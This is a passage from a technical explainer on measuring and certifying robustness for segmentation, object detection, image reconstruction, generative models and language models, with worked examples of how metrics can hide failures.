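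Several other popular measures break at least one rule. LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, passes both through a trained network and adds up the weighted squared differences between the resulting internal features. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The Dice distance, common in medical imaging, is one minus twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The total variation distance subtracts one image from the other and adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the result.

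| Measure | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Squared feature differences (LPIPS) | A feature with values 0, 1 and 2: each step has distance 1, but the direct distance is 4 | Triangle inequality |
| Cosine distance | Directions of 0°, 45° and 90°: each step is 0.29, but the direct distance is 1 | Triangle inequality |
| Dice distance | The sets {a}, {a, b} and {b}: each step is 1/3, but the direct distance is 1 | Triangle inequality |
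| Total variation distance | An image and a uniformly brighter copy: the distance is 0 | Zero only for equal outputs |

The KL divergence isn't symmetric either. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, show that a robustness proof can survive these failures, sometimes at a price. Taking the larger of the two directions, or their sum, makes a measure symmetric. A distance of zero between different outputs doesn't affect the proof, but the resulting guarantee ignores any change that the distance ignores, such as uniform brightening. The triangle inequality is the most important of the three, and an approximate version is enough:

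d(a, c) ≤ γ · [ d(a, b) + d(b, c) ]

γ = 2 works for squared differences and cosine distance. The LPIPS example in the table meets this limit exactly, since 4 = 2 · (1 + 1).

### Center smoothing, step by step

Median smoothing gives a guarantee for a single number. Center smoothing extends the idea to any output with a suitable distance:

1. Run the model on many copies of the input x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
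2. Find the smallest ball, under the chosen output distance, that contains at least half of the outputs. Its centre is the smoothed output, g(x).
3. Choose a perturbation size ε, run the model on a fresh set of noisy copies, and measure how far each output is from g(x).
4. Find a radius R such that the ball of radius R around g(x) would still contain more than half of the noisy outputs after any perturbation up to ε.

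If the ball contains more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs at x, the result behind Cohen and colleagues' certificate guarantees that it also contains more than half of the outputs at any input within ε of x. That threshold is 84% when ε equals σ and 98% when ε is twice σ.

The guarantee is that the smoothed output moves by at most 2R. To prove it, take any perturbed input x′ within ε of x. The ball of radius R around g(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs at x′, and the ball around g(x′) contains at least half. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some output y lies in both balls. The ball around g(x′) is the smallest one that contains half of the outputs, so its radius is at most R. The output y is therefore within R of both centres, and the triangle inequality gives

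d( g(x), g(x′) ) ≤ d( g(x), y ) + d( y, g(x′) ) ≤ R + R = 2R

Finding the smallest ball is NP-complete for distances in general, so Kumar and Goldstein instead choose the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. If the smallest ball has radius r, any two outputs in it are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any one of them covers the rest. The ball at x′ can then have a radius of up to 2R, so the limit in practice is R + 2R = 3R.

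For LPIPS, the factor γ = 2 applies twice. Two outputs in a ball of radius r can be 4r apart, and the final step doubles the sum, giving 2 · (R + 4R) = 10R. Taking the square root of LPIPS gives a slightly better limit. The root is an ordinary straight-line distance between lists of features, so it obeys the triangle inequality and the factor of 3 applies. Squaring the result gives 9R.

### What the experiments certified

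Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on faces, generated images and reconstructed images. They reported medians over 50 random examples, and each example's certificate had a 99% chance of being valid. Smoothing and certifying one example took one to three minutes.

**Face detection.** MTCNN draws a box around a face in photographs from the CelebA dataset. The test used 5,000 noisy copies to find the centre and 10,000 to certify it. With perturbations of 0.1 to 0.5 and noise half as large, the median certified Jaccard distance stayed below 0.2, so for at least half of the photographs the attacked box must overlap the clean one by at least 80%. The certified distance is 3 times R, so R must be below 0.067 to give this result. At these settings R is roughly the 99.95th percentile of the measured distances, so the detector's boxes must have been very stable under noise.

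**Image generation.** BigGAN turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture of 128 × 128 pixels, and the attacker changes the numbers. The method measured output distance with LPIPS, and used 2,000 noisy copies to find the centre and 10,000 to compute the certificate. To save memory, it chose the centre from about 30 candidates. The perturbations were only 0.01 to 0.05. The certified limit rose faster than in the other experiments, which Kumar and Goldstein attribute to the factor of 10, but the smoothed pictures looked much like the originals. The paper gives the safety margin for sampling error as 0.8, which is probably a misprint because its definition allows at most 0.5.

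**Image reconstruction.** One model compressed and restored images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and another rebuilt them from 256 measurements. The test used 10,000 noisy copies to find the centre and a million to compute the certificate, with perturbations of 0.2 to 1.0. The certified total variation distance increased with the perturbation size, and the distance between the smoothed and ordinary outputs stayed well below the certified distance. Kumar and Goldstein give 5,766 as the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images, but two opposite checkerboards are twice as far apart.

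They also repeated this experiment with L2 as the output distance and compared it with an earlier bound for averaged outputs. Their limits were lower than that bound, which was 19.04 for MNIST and 37.69 for CIFAR-10. This is a weak test because the bound is 68% of the largest possible L2 distance between two images.

In all three experiments, the certificate compares one output of the smoothed model with another, so a face detector that always draws the same box would get a perfect result. If the clean image is labelled, the triangle inequality can also limit the distance between the attacked output and the truth. For example, if the smoothed box has a Jaccard distance of 0.3 from the true face and the certified limit is 0.2, the attacked box is at most 0.5 from the true face, which guarantees an IoU of at least 0.5.

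### How a mask can lose an object and keep its score

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel. The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the output is of little use as a measure of robustness here. An image from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has about 2.1 million pixels, and some are almost always close to switching class. Testers usually score the whole mask because one changed pixel is not a failure, but an average over the mask can hide the loss of an object.

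For example, a 100 × 100 pixel mask might contain a car of 40 × 50 pixels, a pedestrian of 5 × 16 pixels and road everywhere else. The model labels every pixel correctly until an attack makes it label the pedestrian's 80 pixels as road.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 100% | 99.2% |
| IoU for the car | 1 | 1 |
| IoU for the road | 1 | 0.99 |
| IoU for the pedestrian | 1 | 0 |
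| Mean IoU over the three classes | 1 | 0.66 |

If the attack had removed 80 pixels from the edge of the car instead, pixel accuracy would still be 99.2%, but the car's IoU would be 0.96 and no object would be missing.

Mean IoU drops when the pedestrian is lost in this single image, but benchmarks usually pool each class's pixels over all images before computing IoU. If a second image contains a nearby pedestrian who covers 4,000 pixels and whom the model segments perfectly, the pooled pedestrian IoU is 4,000/4,080 = 0.98, even though one of the two pedestrians is missing from the predictions. Averaging the per-image pedestrian IoUs gives 0.5.

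This also happens with real models. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) attacked Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, on small objects in KITTI, a driving dataset. A PGD attack limited to 1/255 lowered pixel accuracy on the objects from 63.4% to 49.2%. Accuracy on the background rose from 99.1% to 99.6%, because a model that misses an object labels more pixels as background.

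Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, compared pooled and image-by-image scores for adversarially trained models. They ran ten attacks on every image, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and kept the most damaging result. Models trained on half clean and half attacked images scored close to zero on every measure. Two models trained only on attacked images did better. Their scores on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, are below, with the clean score in brackets.

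| Mean IoU under attack (%) | SEA-AT-Tiny | SegPGD-AT-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled by class | 32.79 (72.09) | 5.88 (23.27) |
| Averaged by image | 13.20 (74.07) | 13.31 (36.10) |
| Averaged by image, without background | 7.31 (42.29) | 3.59 (13.55) |

SEA-AT-Tiny is far ahead on the pooled score but level with SegPGD-AT-100 on the image average. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that SEA-AT-Tiny learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. In their examples, the attacks deleted small birds completely but left much of a large one. However, SEA-AT-Tiny leads again when the background (74% of the pixels) is left out, so some of SegPGD-AT-100's image average seems to come from labelling background correctly.

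*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, tested 76 segmentation models and found that mean IoU, mean class accuracy and pixel accuracy correlate strongly. This doesn't contradict Halmosi and colleagues, because none of those three scores is averaged image by image. Nearly all the segmentation models failed completely under the benchmark's L-infinity attacks at 8/255, so only its weaker L2 attacks could rank them.

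Image-level scores also let a tester look at the worst cases. *RankSEG-RMA* (2025) sorts images by their IoU and averages only the lowest few percent. One of its worst cases is a kidney scan, unaltered by any attack, that shows a tumour in two adjacent parts. The standard way of turning probabilities into a mask almost misses the smaller part.

IoU has the opposite problem of penalizing slight shifts of small objects heavily. Moving the 5 × 16 pedestrian sideways by one pixel lowers its IoU to 0.67, while the same shift leaves the 40 × 50 car at 0.95. A single IoU tolerance for both objects is therefore either too strict for the pedestrian or too loose for the car.

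### Certificates for masks

A mask is a set of pixel classifications, so Cohen and colleagues' certificate can be applied to each pixel. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) identify two problems with certifying a mask this way. If the certificate covers the whole mask, a single unstable pixel reduces its radius to almost zero. Each pixel's certificate also has a small probability α of being wrong, so the probability that at least one of N certificates is wrong can be as high as min(Nα, 1). With α = 0.001 and 2.1 million pixels, this bound is 1, so the certificates provide no joint guarantee.

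The SegCertify method lets the model abstain on unstable pixels. It keeps a pixel's class only if a statistical test shows that the class appears in more than a share τ of the noisy copies. All the pixels it keeps have the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). It also makes the tests strict enough to keep the chance of any error in the whole mask below 0.1%.

The stricter tests require more noisy copies. If a class's true share at a pixel is only τ, the probability that all n copies give the pixel that class is τⁿ. To pass the strictest test on a Cityscapes image, τⁿ must be below 0.001 divided by 2.1 million. Even when all copies agree, this takes 75 copies at τ = 0.75 and 419 at τ = 0.95. This requirement also explains why Fischer and colleagues, using 300 copies, saw certified accuracy drop sharply once τ rose above 0.92.

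The table shows results for 100 images from each dataset, at full image scale. Pascal Context has 59 object and scene classes.

| | Cityscapes: accuracy | Cityscapes: mean IoU | Cityscapes: abstained | Pascal Context: accuracy | Pascal Context: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 97% | 0.81 | – | 77% | – |
| Model trained with noise | 91% | 0.57 | – | 53% | – |
| Certified at radius 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 55% | 22% |
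| Certified at radius 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 17% | 41% |

Certifying a Cityscapes image at radius 0.17 took 93 seconds, compared with half a second for an ordinary prediction. The model tends to abstain where classes meet, which affects small objects most. In the toy mask, 38 of the pedestrian's 80 pixels (48%) are on its outline, compared with 9% of the car's. The model could therefore abstain on much of a distant person even if its overall abstention rate is 11%.

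Center smoothing avoids the many tests because it certifies one distance for the whole mask. But like other averages, that distance may change little when a small object is lost. If the car and pedestrian count as one foreground set of 2,080 pixels, losing the pedestrian changes the Jaccard distance by only 0.04.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* compares the attacked mask with the true one instead. A tester can ask how low a chosen score can fall at a given perturbation size, or how large a perturbation must be to push the score below a chosen level. The method uses networks with a known Lipschitz constant, and it takes into account that an attacker has to divide one perturbation between many pixels. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the certified radii of the correctly labelled pixels, in increasing order. An L2 perturbation of size ε can flip at most n pixels,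 where n is the largest number for which

R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ² ≤ ε²

Suppose all 10,000 pixels in the toy mask have a radius of 0.1 and ε is 1. No pixel has a guarantee on its own, but each flip uses 0.01 of a shared budget of 1, so at most 100 pixels can flip together and pixel accuracy stays at 99% or above. The budget is still enough to erase the pedestrian, which uses only 0.8. The method can also certify a chosen subset of pixels, so a tester can check the pedestrian separately and would find a guaranteed accuracy of zero. Certification takes less than 0.1 seconds for an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing.

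### Boxes that vanish, move or turn

An object detector returns a list of boxes with labels and confidence scores. An attack can remove a box, move it, change its label or add a box where there is no object. The standard score, average precision, counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. It combines the share of returned boxes that are correct with the share of objects that are found. With a threshold of 0.5, a box still counts as correct after its IoU falls from 0.95 to 0.55, but not after a fall from 0.51 to 0.49.

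Recent benchmarks therefore report several scores, which can rank detectors differently. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested detectors that find whatever object a user names, keeping the images fixed and changing the wording, for example from "bicycle" to "bike". On 1,000 images from the LVIS dataset, with four equivalent prompts for each of 30 classes, average precision was as follows.

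| Detector | Mean over prompts | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 71.59 | 68.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 51.60 | 34.96 |
| YOLO-World | 49.66 | 42.66 |
| OWL-ViT | 39.83 | 32.28 |

Grounding DINO has a higher mean score than YOLO-World but a much lower worst-prompt score. With only four prompts, one bad wording has a large effect. Removing one prompt per class can raise Grounding DINO's worst-prompt score by 12.8 points.

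Thakur and Singhal also warn against relying on agreement between outputs. If only one of 20 prompts finds an object, 90% of the pairs of prompts agree, because both miss it. They therefore report agreement alongside the detection rate, which is 5% in this example. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue images, separates box movement from missed detections by comparing boxes from the clean and corrupted images only for people detected in both. A detector could therefore look stable on this measure even if corruption makes it miss every difficult person.

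A count of detections can mislead as well. *Fluently Lying* (2026) subtracts the percentage of boxes an attack removes from the percentage of average precision lost. In one test the difference was 63 points, so a monitor that only counted boxes would have missed most of the damage. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which studies printed patches that fool vision-language models, sorts failures into no box, a box around the patch, and a box elsewhere.

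For self-driving cars, direction matters too. If a predicted box around a car turns by 180°, it covers the same space and its IoU is still 1, but the car seems to face the other way. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that, among correctly identified objects, attacks disturbed orientation more than size or position. One attack on one detector caused fewer wrong predictions but left the boxes badly misoriented. The paper concludes that average precision alone is not enough to measure robustness.

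The type of perturbation can also change which detectors look robust. Across the 61 detectors in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, robustness to attacks did not correlate with robustness to blur, noise and weather. The benchmark scored each detector by its worst result over all such corruptions, and these scores were so low that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

### Medical images and the detail that disappears

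An MRI scanner records measurements, and software reconstructs an image from them. Kumar and Goldstein cite four studies, including *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) by Antun, Renna and colleagues, for attacks that made reconstruction models add artefacts or miss details such as tumours.

Such an error may add little to an ordinary distance between images. The table compares four changes to a 256 × 256 pixel image with brightness values between 0 and 1. Only the first would affect a diagnosis.

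| Change | L2 distance | Largest change to a pixel | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 × 5 lesion with a contrast of 0.3 disappears | 1.5 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Every pixel gets brighter by 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Random noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 2.56 | about 0.04 | about 1,470 |
| A sharp edge 100 pixels long, with a contrast of 0.8, moves by one pixel | 8 | 0.8 | 162 |

Under each distance, at least one of the harmless changes is larger than the missing lesion. A tolerance that allows the harmless changes would therefore also allow the lesion to disappear. LPIPS might do better or worse, depending on whether its network learned features that respond to small lesions.

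Even with a perfect distance, an accurate model may need to be highly sensitive. Suppose two patients are identical except that one has this lesion, which changes the scanner's measurements by only 0.01. A model that reconstructs both patients correctly must change its output by 1.5, so its local Lipschitz constant is at least 150. A model with a Lipschitz constant of 10 can change its output by at most 0.1, so its errors on the two patients add up to at least 1.4. It must miss most of the lesion in the patient who has it, falsely show most of it in the other, or do some of each.

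If the scanner's own noise is larger than 0.01, the sensitive model is no safer, because noise alone could make a lesion appear or disappear. The measurements don't contain enough information to tell the two patients apart, and a better model can't supply it. In Kumar and Goldstein's reconstruction test, the model had to reconstruct the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image from 256 measurements. Changes to the image in at least 2,816 independent directions leave those measurements the same, so the model has to fill in that part of the picture from what it learned in training. A certificate against perturbed measurements can't show whether the model filled it in correctly.

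A tester can measure the area of interest separately, as with the pedestrian. Within the lesion's 25 pixels, the average change is 0.3 when the lesion disappears and 0.01 when the image brightens. Someone has to mark the important details in advance, which is possible for a known lesion but not for a false one that the model adds, since it could appear anywhere in the image.

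## Can a model that generates varied outputs have low sensitivity?

A generator can produce varied outputs and still be insensitive to harmless changes in the condition, the input the user supplies, such as a prompt or a photograph to edit. The variety can come from the latent code, the random numbers set by the seed that the model starts from. For example, a text-to-image model can draw thousands of different pictures for the prompt "a dog in a park", and its users want this variety. But if the outputs fall into clearly separate groups, the model must be very sensitive to small changes at some values of the latent code.

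### What robustness means for each input

A generator g(z, c) takes a latent code z and a condition c, such as a prompt. Changing z should change the picture. Since no particular picture is correct for a given z and prompt, the change is a failure only if the new picture is malformed or doesn't match the prompt. Robustness to z therefore means that nearly every z gives an acceptable output. The Lipschitz constant with respect to z doesn't measure this, since a model that draws the same dog for every z has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Stability under small changes to z is still useful if an attacker can alter z, as in Kumar and Goldstein's certificate for BigGAN.

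Rewording the condition without changing its meaning should leave the distribution of outputs over all seeds the same. "A dog in a park" and "a park with a dog in it" should produce the same range of pictures with the same frequencies, even if the same seed gives a poodle for the first prompt and a terrier for the second. If "dog" becomes "cat", the distribution should change. The true function now maps a condition to a distribution instead of a single output.

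### Why variety needs a steep slope

In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) studied generators that pass Gaussian noise through a single network. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) work this way, and so do variational autoencoders (VAEs) when they generate new images. Because Gaussian noise has no gaps and the network is continuous, moving gradually from an input that gives one kind of output to an input that gives another also produces outputs in between. To make these in-between outputs rare, the network must make the transition within a tiny range of inputs, so its slope there must be steep.

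Suppose a model maps a standard normal number z to an output, and the outputs should form two equally likely normal clusters, centered at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the mapping is increasing, it sends z = 0 to an output of 0. Its slope there is the density of z divided by the density of the outputs, which is 0.4 / (0.4 · exp(−12.5)), or about 268,000. For clusters centered at −m and m, the slope is exp(m²/2), which is about 7 for m = 2, 90 for m = 3 and 3,000 for m = 4.

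Salmona and colleagues prove that no generator of this distribution can have a smaller Lipschitz constant, however many random numbers it starts from. For two Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ whose centres are a distance D apart, the general limit is

L(g) ≥ σ · exp( D²/(8σ²) − Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2 )

where λ is the share of outputs in one cluster. Unequal clusters need less steepness. If only 10% of the outputs belong near −5, the minimum falls from about 268,000 to 118,000.

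The table compares the exact generator with three flatter ones. "Balanced" means that outputs below −2.5 are as common as outputs above 2.5.

| Generator | Steepest slope | Outputs between −2.5 and 2.5 | Clusters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0 | 0% | One point |
| z + 5 | 1 | 0.6% | One |
| Any balanced generator with slopes up to 5 | 5 | At least 38% | Both |
| Exact generator | 268,000 | 0.6% | Both |

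The 38% follows from the slope limit. A generator with a slope of at most 5 needs a range of codes at least 1 wide to go from −2.5 to 2.5, and the range from −0.5 to 0.5 contains 38% of the codes. A generator with a low Lipschitz constant must therefore either drop a cluster or produce many outputs that belong to neither cluster. Of the four generators, the exact one has the worst Lipschitz score.

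Measuring the slope at random codes, as CLEVER does at random points around an image, would probably miss the steep part. The exact generator's median slope is about 1.6, and only 0.6% of codes produce outputs between −2.5 and 2.5.

Salmona and colleagues saw both failures when they trained networks on 50,000 numbers from pairs of clusters. With clusters at −10 and 10, the VAE produced many values in between, while the GAN produced few such values but missed parts of the distribution. When spectral normalization, a common way to stabilize training, capped the GAN's Lipschitz constant at 1, the GAN produced mostly one cluster. With limits of 5, 15 and 25, it began to produce both clusters, but its training became less stable.

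How much this matters for photographs depends on whether they form separate clusters, which Salmona and colleagues call an open question. They suggest that GANs' good results on faces may mean that face photographs don't form separate clusters. Letting the user specify the cluster can also remove the problem, because the generator can then output z + 5 or z − 5, which gives the exact distribution with a slope of 1.

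### Diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, using the same network each time. In tests by Salmona and colleagues, a diffusion model produced both clusters although its network had a relatively small Lipschitz constant. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the whole process from noise to output. Stretching can multiply across steps, so 50 steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.284 can together stretch them by a factor of 268,000. Salmona and colleagues think it likely that the whole process has a much larger Lipschitz constant than the network.

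The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore not a valid measure of the generator's sensitivity to its random numbers. Some diffusion models also add fresh noise at every step. The theorem covers the starting noise and this added noise together, so a tester who changes only the starting noise perturbs only part of the random input.

On noisy copies of one handwritten 3 and one 7, the diffusion model kept the digits separate but produced them in the wrong proportions. A test of variety should therefore check whether each kind of output appears and how often.

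### Attacks on variational autoencoders

A VAE can also reconstruct images. Its encoder turns an image into a latent code, usually with some random noise, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. The condition is now the input image, and the correct output is a copy of it. The attacker wants a bad copy, but it isn't obvious how bad the copy must be for the attack to count as a success.

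Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, imagined two people who use a VAE to compress the pictures they send each other. An attacker gives the sender a slightly altered picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns its code into a different picture, such as a request for money. Kos and colleagues tested three attacks:

- The classifier attack trains a classifier on the latent codes and alters the image until the classifier assigns its code to the target class.
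- The output attack makes the reconstruction resemble that of a target image.
- The latent attack makes the code itself resemble a target code.

To measure success, they ran the altered image through the VAE, encoded the reconstruction and applied the classifier to the new code. The attack succeeded if the classifier chose the target digit. Checking the reconstruction matters because an attack can fool the classifier without changing the reconstruction in the intended way. When the classifier attack tried to turn MNIST digits into a 4, the classifier labelled every altered image as a 4, but none of the reconstructions passed the test, and most looked like a 5. The latent attack, aimed at the average code for a 4, succeeded for 54% to 100% of images, depending on the original digit.

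The measure still needs classes. For the face photographs in CelebA, which have no natural classes, Kos and colleagues judged the reconstructions by eye.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, replaced the class change with a tolerance r. A VAE is r-robust to a perturbation if more than half of its noisy reconstructions stay within a distance r of the clean reconstruction made without encoder noise. The robustness margin R is the largest perturbation size up to which this holds. For small perturbations,

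R ≥ s · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

where s is the smallest standard deviation of the encoder's noise, p is the share of reconstructions within r when the input is unperturbed, and ‖J‖ is the norm of the encoder's Jacobian. Like the randomized smoothing radius, this is a margin divided by a slope, but the noise comes from the VAE itself. With s = 0.5, p = 0.84 and ‖J‖ = 0.25, the guaranteed margin is about 2. More noise raises s but can lower p, and at p = 0.5 nothing remains of the margin.

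In the experiments, attacks did less damage when margins were larger. A training method called β-VAE, which pushes the codes harder towards a fixed noise distribution, increased the encoder's noise, reduced its Jacobian and enlarged the margin. Pushing the codes too hard ruined the reconstructions.

But a VAE that returns the same blurred average for every image has an unlimited margin, because no attack can change its output. It would do badly on another measure that Camuto and colleagues used, the likelihood of the original image given the attacked code. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) instead uses the change in this log-likelihood as its success measure, which gives the blurred VAE a perfect score of zero.

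*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) guarantees a margin against every perturbation up to a given size and finds that the networks' Lipschitz constant affects the margin far more than the encoder's noise does. But limiting the decoder's slope would bring back the trade-off between low sensitivity and varied outputs.

Even without an attack, a VAE doesn't reconstruct images perfectly. In *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024), reconstructions had an average LPIPS distance of 0.10 for clean images and 0.43 to 0.58 for attacked images, so only the increase over 0.10 is due to the attacks.

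### Rewording a prompt for an image or video

Recent studies of text-to-image and text-to-video models mostly perturb the prompt, and they disagree about what to compare afterwards.

*MetaLogic* (2025) compares pairs of images generated from logically equivalent prompts. For Flux.dev and DALL-E 3, reordering a prompt, as in "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat", gave mismatched images in 54% of cases. For distributive rewordings, such as changing "a red cup and a red plate" to "a red cup and plate", the rate was 86%. The mismatches included missing objects, duplicates and changed positions. A missing object is wrong under either prompt, but a changed position may be ordinary variety if the prompt doesn't say where things go.

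Comparing the image with the original prompt avoids penalizing variety among images that fit the prompt. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) changes a few characters of a prompt, choosing the edits that most alter the text encoder's output. It then scores how well the generated image matches the original prompt, using CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space. The image generator SDXL scored significantly higher with more robust text encoders when the attacker could change at least one character. However, a generator that produces the same suitable image every time can score as well as one that varies its images.

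Because video also involves motion, *T2VAttack* (2025) attacks two scores, one for how well the video matches the text and one for how things move between frames.

*VARI* (2026) trains a text-to-video model on groups of prompts with the same meaning and reports a gain of 1.64 points over the strongest method that handles prompts individually. It also reports that different seeds still give different videos and that the model still responds when a prompt's meaning changes. A model that had become stable by ignoring its inputs would fail both checks.

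Some of the variation comes from the measurement. Vemishetty (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, had GPT-4o describe an image, gave the description to an image generator, and had GPT-4o describe the result. Five Stable Diffusion and Janus models struggled to reproduce even a simple shape in a given location. But GPT-4o can also describe the same image in different ways, which adds to the difference between the two descriptions. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) points out that alignment scores vary with the generator's random noise even for the same prompt.

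### Two runs on the same input already differ

Suppose prompts A and B have the same meaning, and each gives outputs near −5 half the time and near 5 the other half, as in the earlier example. The two output distributions are identical. A tester runs each prompt once with a new seed and measures the distance between the outputs. Half the time, the outputs come from different clusters and are about 10 apart. Otherwise, they are about 1.1 apart on average. The mean distance is therefore 5.6. Two runs of prompt A are also 5.6 apart on average, so the rewording has no effect, though a tester who only compared A with B could mistake the distance for high sensitivity to wording.

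*VARI* reuses the same seed for different wordings to reduce this random variation. This works well if the generator responds to the latent code in the same way under both prompts. But if it responds to z under B as it would to −z under A, the two outputs in every pair fall on opposite sides of zero, even though the distributions are still identical because z and −z are equally likely.

| Comparison | Mean distance between outputs |
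|---|---|
| A and A, new seeds | 5.6 |
| A and B, new seeds | 5.6 |
| A and A, same seed | 0 |
| A and B, same seed | 10 |

The last result matters to people who keep the seed and edit the prompt to adjust an image, because they would get a completely different image. People who draw a new seed each time would not notice the change.

The mismatch rates in *MetaLogic* need a similar baseline. A rate of 54% is evidence of sensitivity to wording only if images generated from the same prompt with different seeds mismatch less often.

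### Testing whether the distribution has changed

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, build the same-input baseline into a test called distribution-based perturbation analysis. Its null hypothesis is that the original and the perturbed prompt give the same distribution of answers. The test has four steps:

1. Run each prompt k times.
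2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Compute the cosine similarity between every two answers to the original prompt, and between every original answer and every perturbed one.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. The statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and it also serves as the effect size.
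4. Pool the 2k answers, split them at random into two groups and recompute the statistic, many times over. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits with a statistic at least as large as the real one.

If the prompts have the same effect, it doesn't matter which answer came from which prompt, so splitting the answers by prompt should look like splitting them at random. In the example with prompts A and B, both sets of similarities have the same distribution, and the test should find a significant difference only at its chosen false-positive rate.

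The test has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities between them, because the similarities are correlated. With k = 20, the 190 similarities between original answers and the 400 between the two groups all come from the same 40 answers. An earlier version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), shuffled the similarities as if they were interchangeable.

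The statistic can miss a loss of variety. Suppose a model recommends surgery half the time and radiation half the time, and after a perturbation it always recommends surgery. Two original answers agree half the time, and so do an original and a perturbed answer, so the two sets of similarities look the same even though the model no longer recommends radiation. Rauba and colleagues warn that a non-significant result doesn't prove that the distributions are identical.

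Energy distance, one of the alternatives tried, can detect this change. In its standard form, it is twice the average distance between the two groups, minus the average distances within each of the two groups. If the distance between different recommendations is 1, the energy distance is 2 · 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

### What the test finds in language models

Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a medical question, then asked it again with "Act as" and a role in front. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and four others (comedian, robot from the future, NeurIPS reviewer and child) to change them. The table shows how many roles had a significant effect at the 5% level.

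| Model | Medical roles (expected: 0) | Other roles (expected: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that smaller models are less robust. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, with the same counts as GPT-3.5. Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt look perfectly stable under the medical roles, but they showed no significant response to the other roles either. The instruction may not have affected their answers, or the answers may have varied so much that the test needed more samples to detect a change.

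The effect size isn't zero even when the test finds no change. GPT-4's medical roles had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, and its largest effect, for the comedian role, was 0.32. A raw effect size of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without its own baseline.

The choice of embedding matters even more. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5 with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all eight roles did with three other embedding models, though the medical roles' effects were still much smaller than the child role's. The results also depended on the distance measure. All eight roles were significant under energy distance, but only three were under Wasserstein distance. The paper's summary table nevertheless describes the significance decisions as consistent across measures.

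The null hypothesis is that the output distributions are identical, but almost any change to a prompt will alter the probabilities slightly, and a good test will detect this with enough samples. A significant result therefore shows that the distribution probably changed, but not that the change matters. A tester still has to choose a tolerance for the effect size, as with numeric outputs, and this tolerance depends on the embedding.

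In their second experiment, Rauba and colleagues also checked whether models respond when they should. They asked models for advice on preventing heart disease and varied the patient's details. Some changes, such as a different name, shouldn't affect the advice, but a change in cholesterol or diabetes status that moves the patient into another risk group should. A good model changes its answers often when relevant details change and rarely when irrelevant ones do, so a model that ignores its prompt can't score well. The best model depended on the false-positive rate the tester would accept. Phi-3 detected the most relevant changes at a rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B detected the most at 5%.

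## What counts as a small change in translation and speech recognition?

In translation, a change to the input is small if it preserves the meaning, however many letters it alters, and no norm measures changes in meaning. In speech recognition, the input is a waveform, so a norm can measure the size of a change to it. But the output is text, and the usual output distance counts wrong words without regard to their meaning.

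### Why pixel norms have no counterpart in text

Every colour value in an image can change by 1/255 without anyone noticing. Text has no equivalent, because the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole character, which readers can usually see. A tester can count such edits, but the count doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. Replacing one letter turns "The drug is now safe" into "The drug is not safe" and reverses the meaning, while moving "now" to the end of the sentence takes more edits and leaves the meaning the same.

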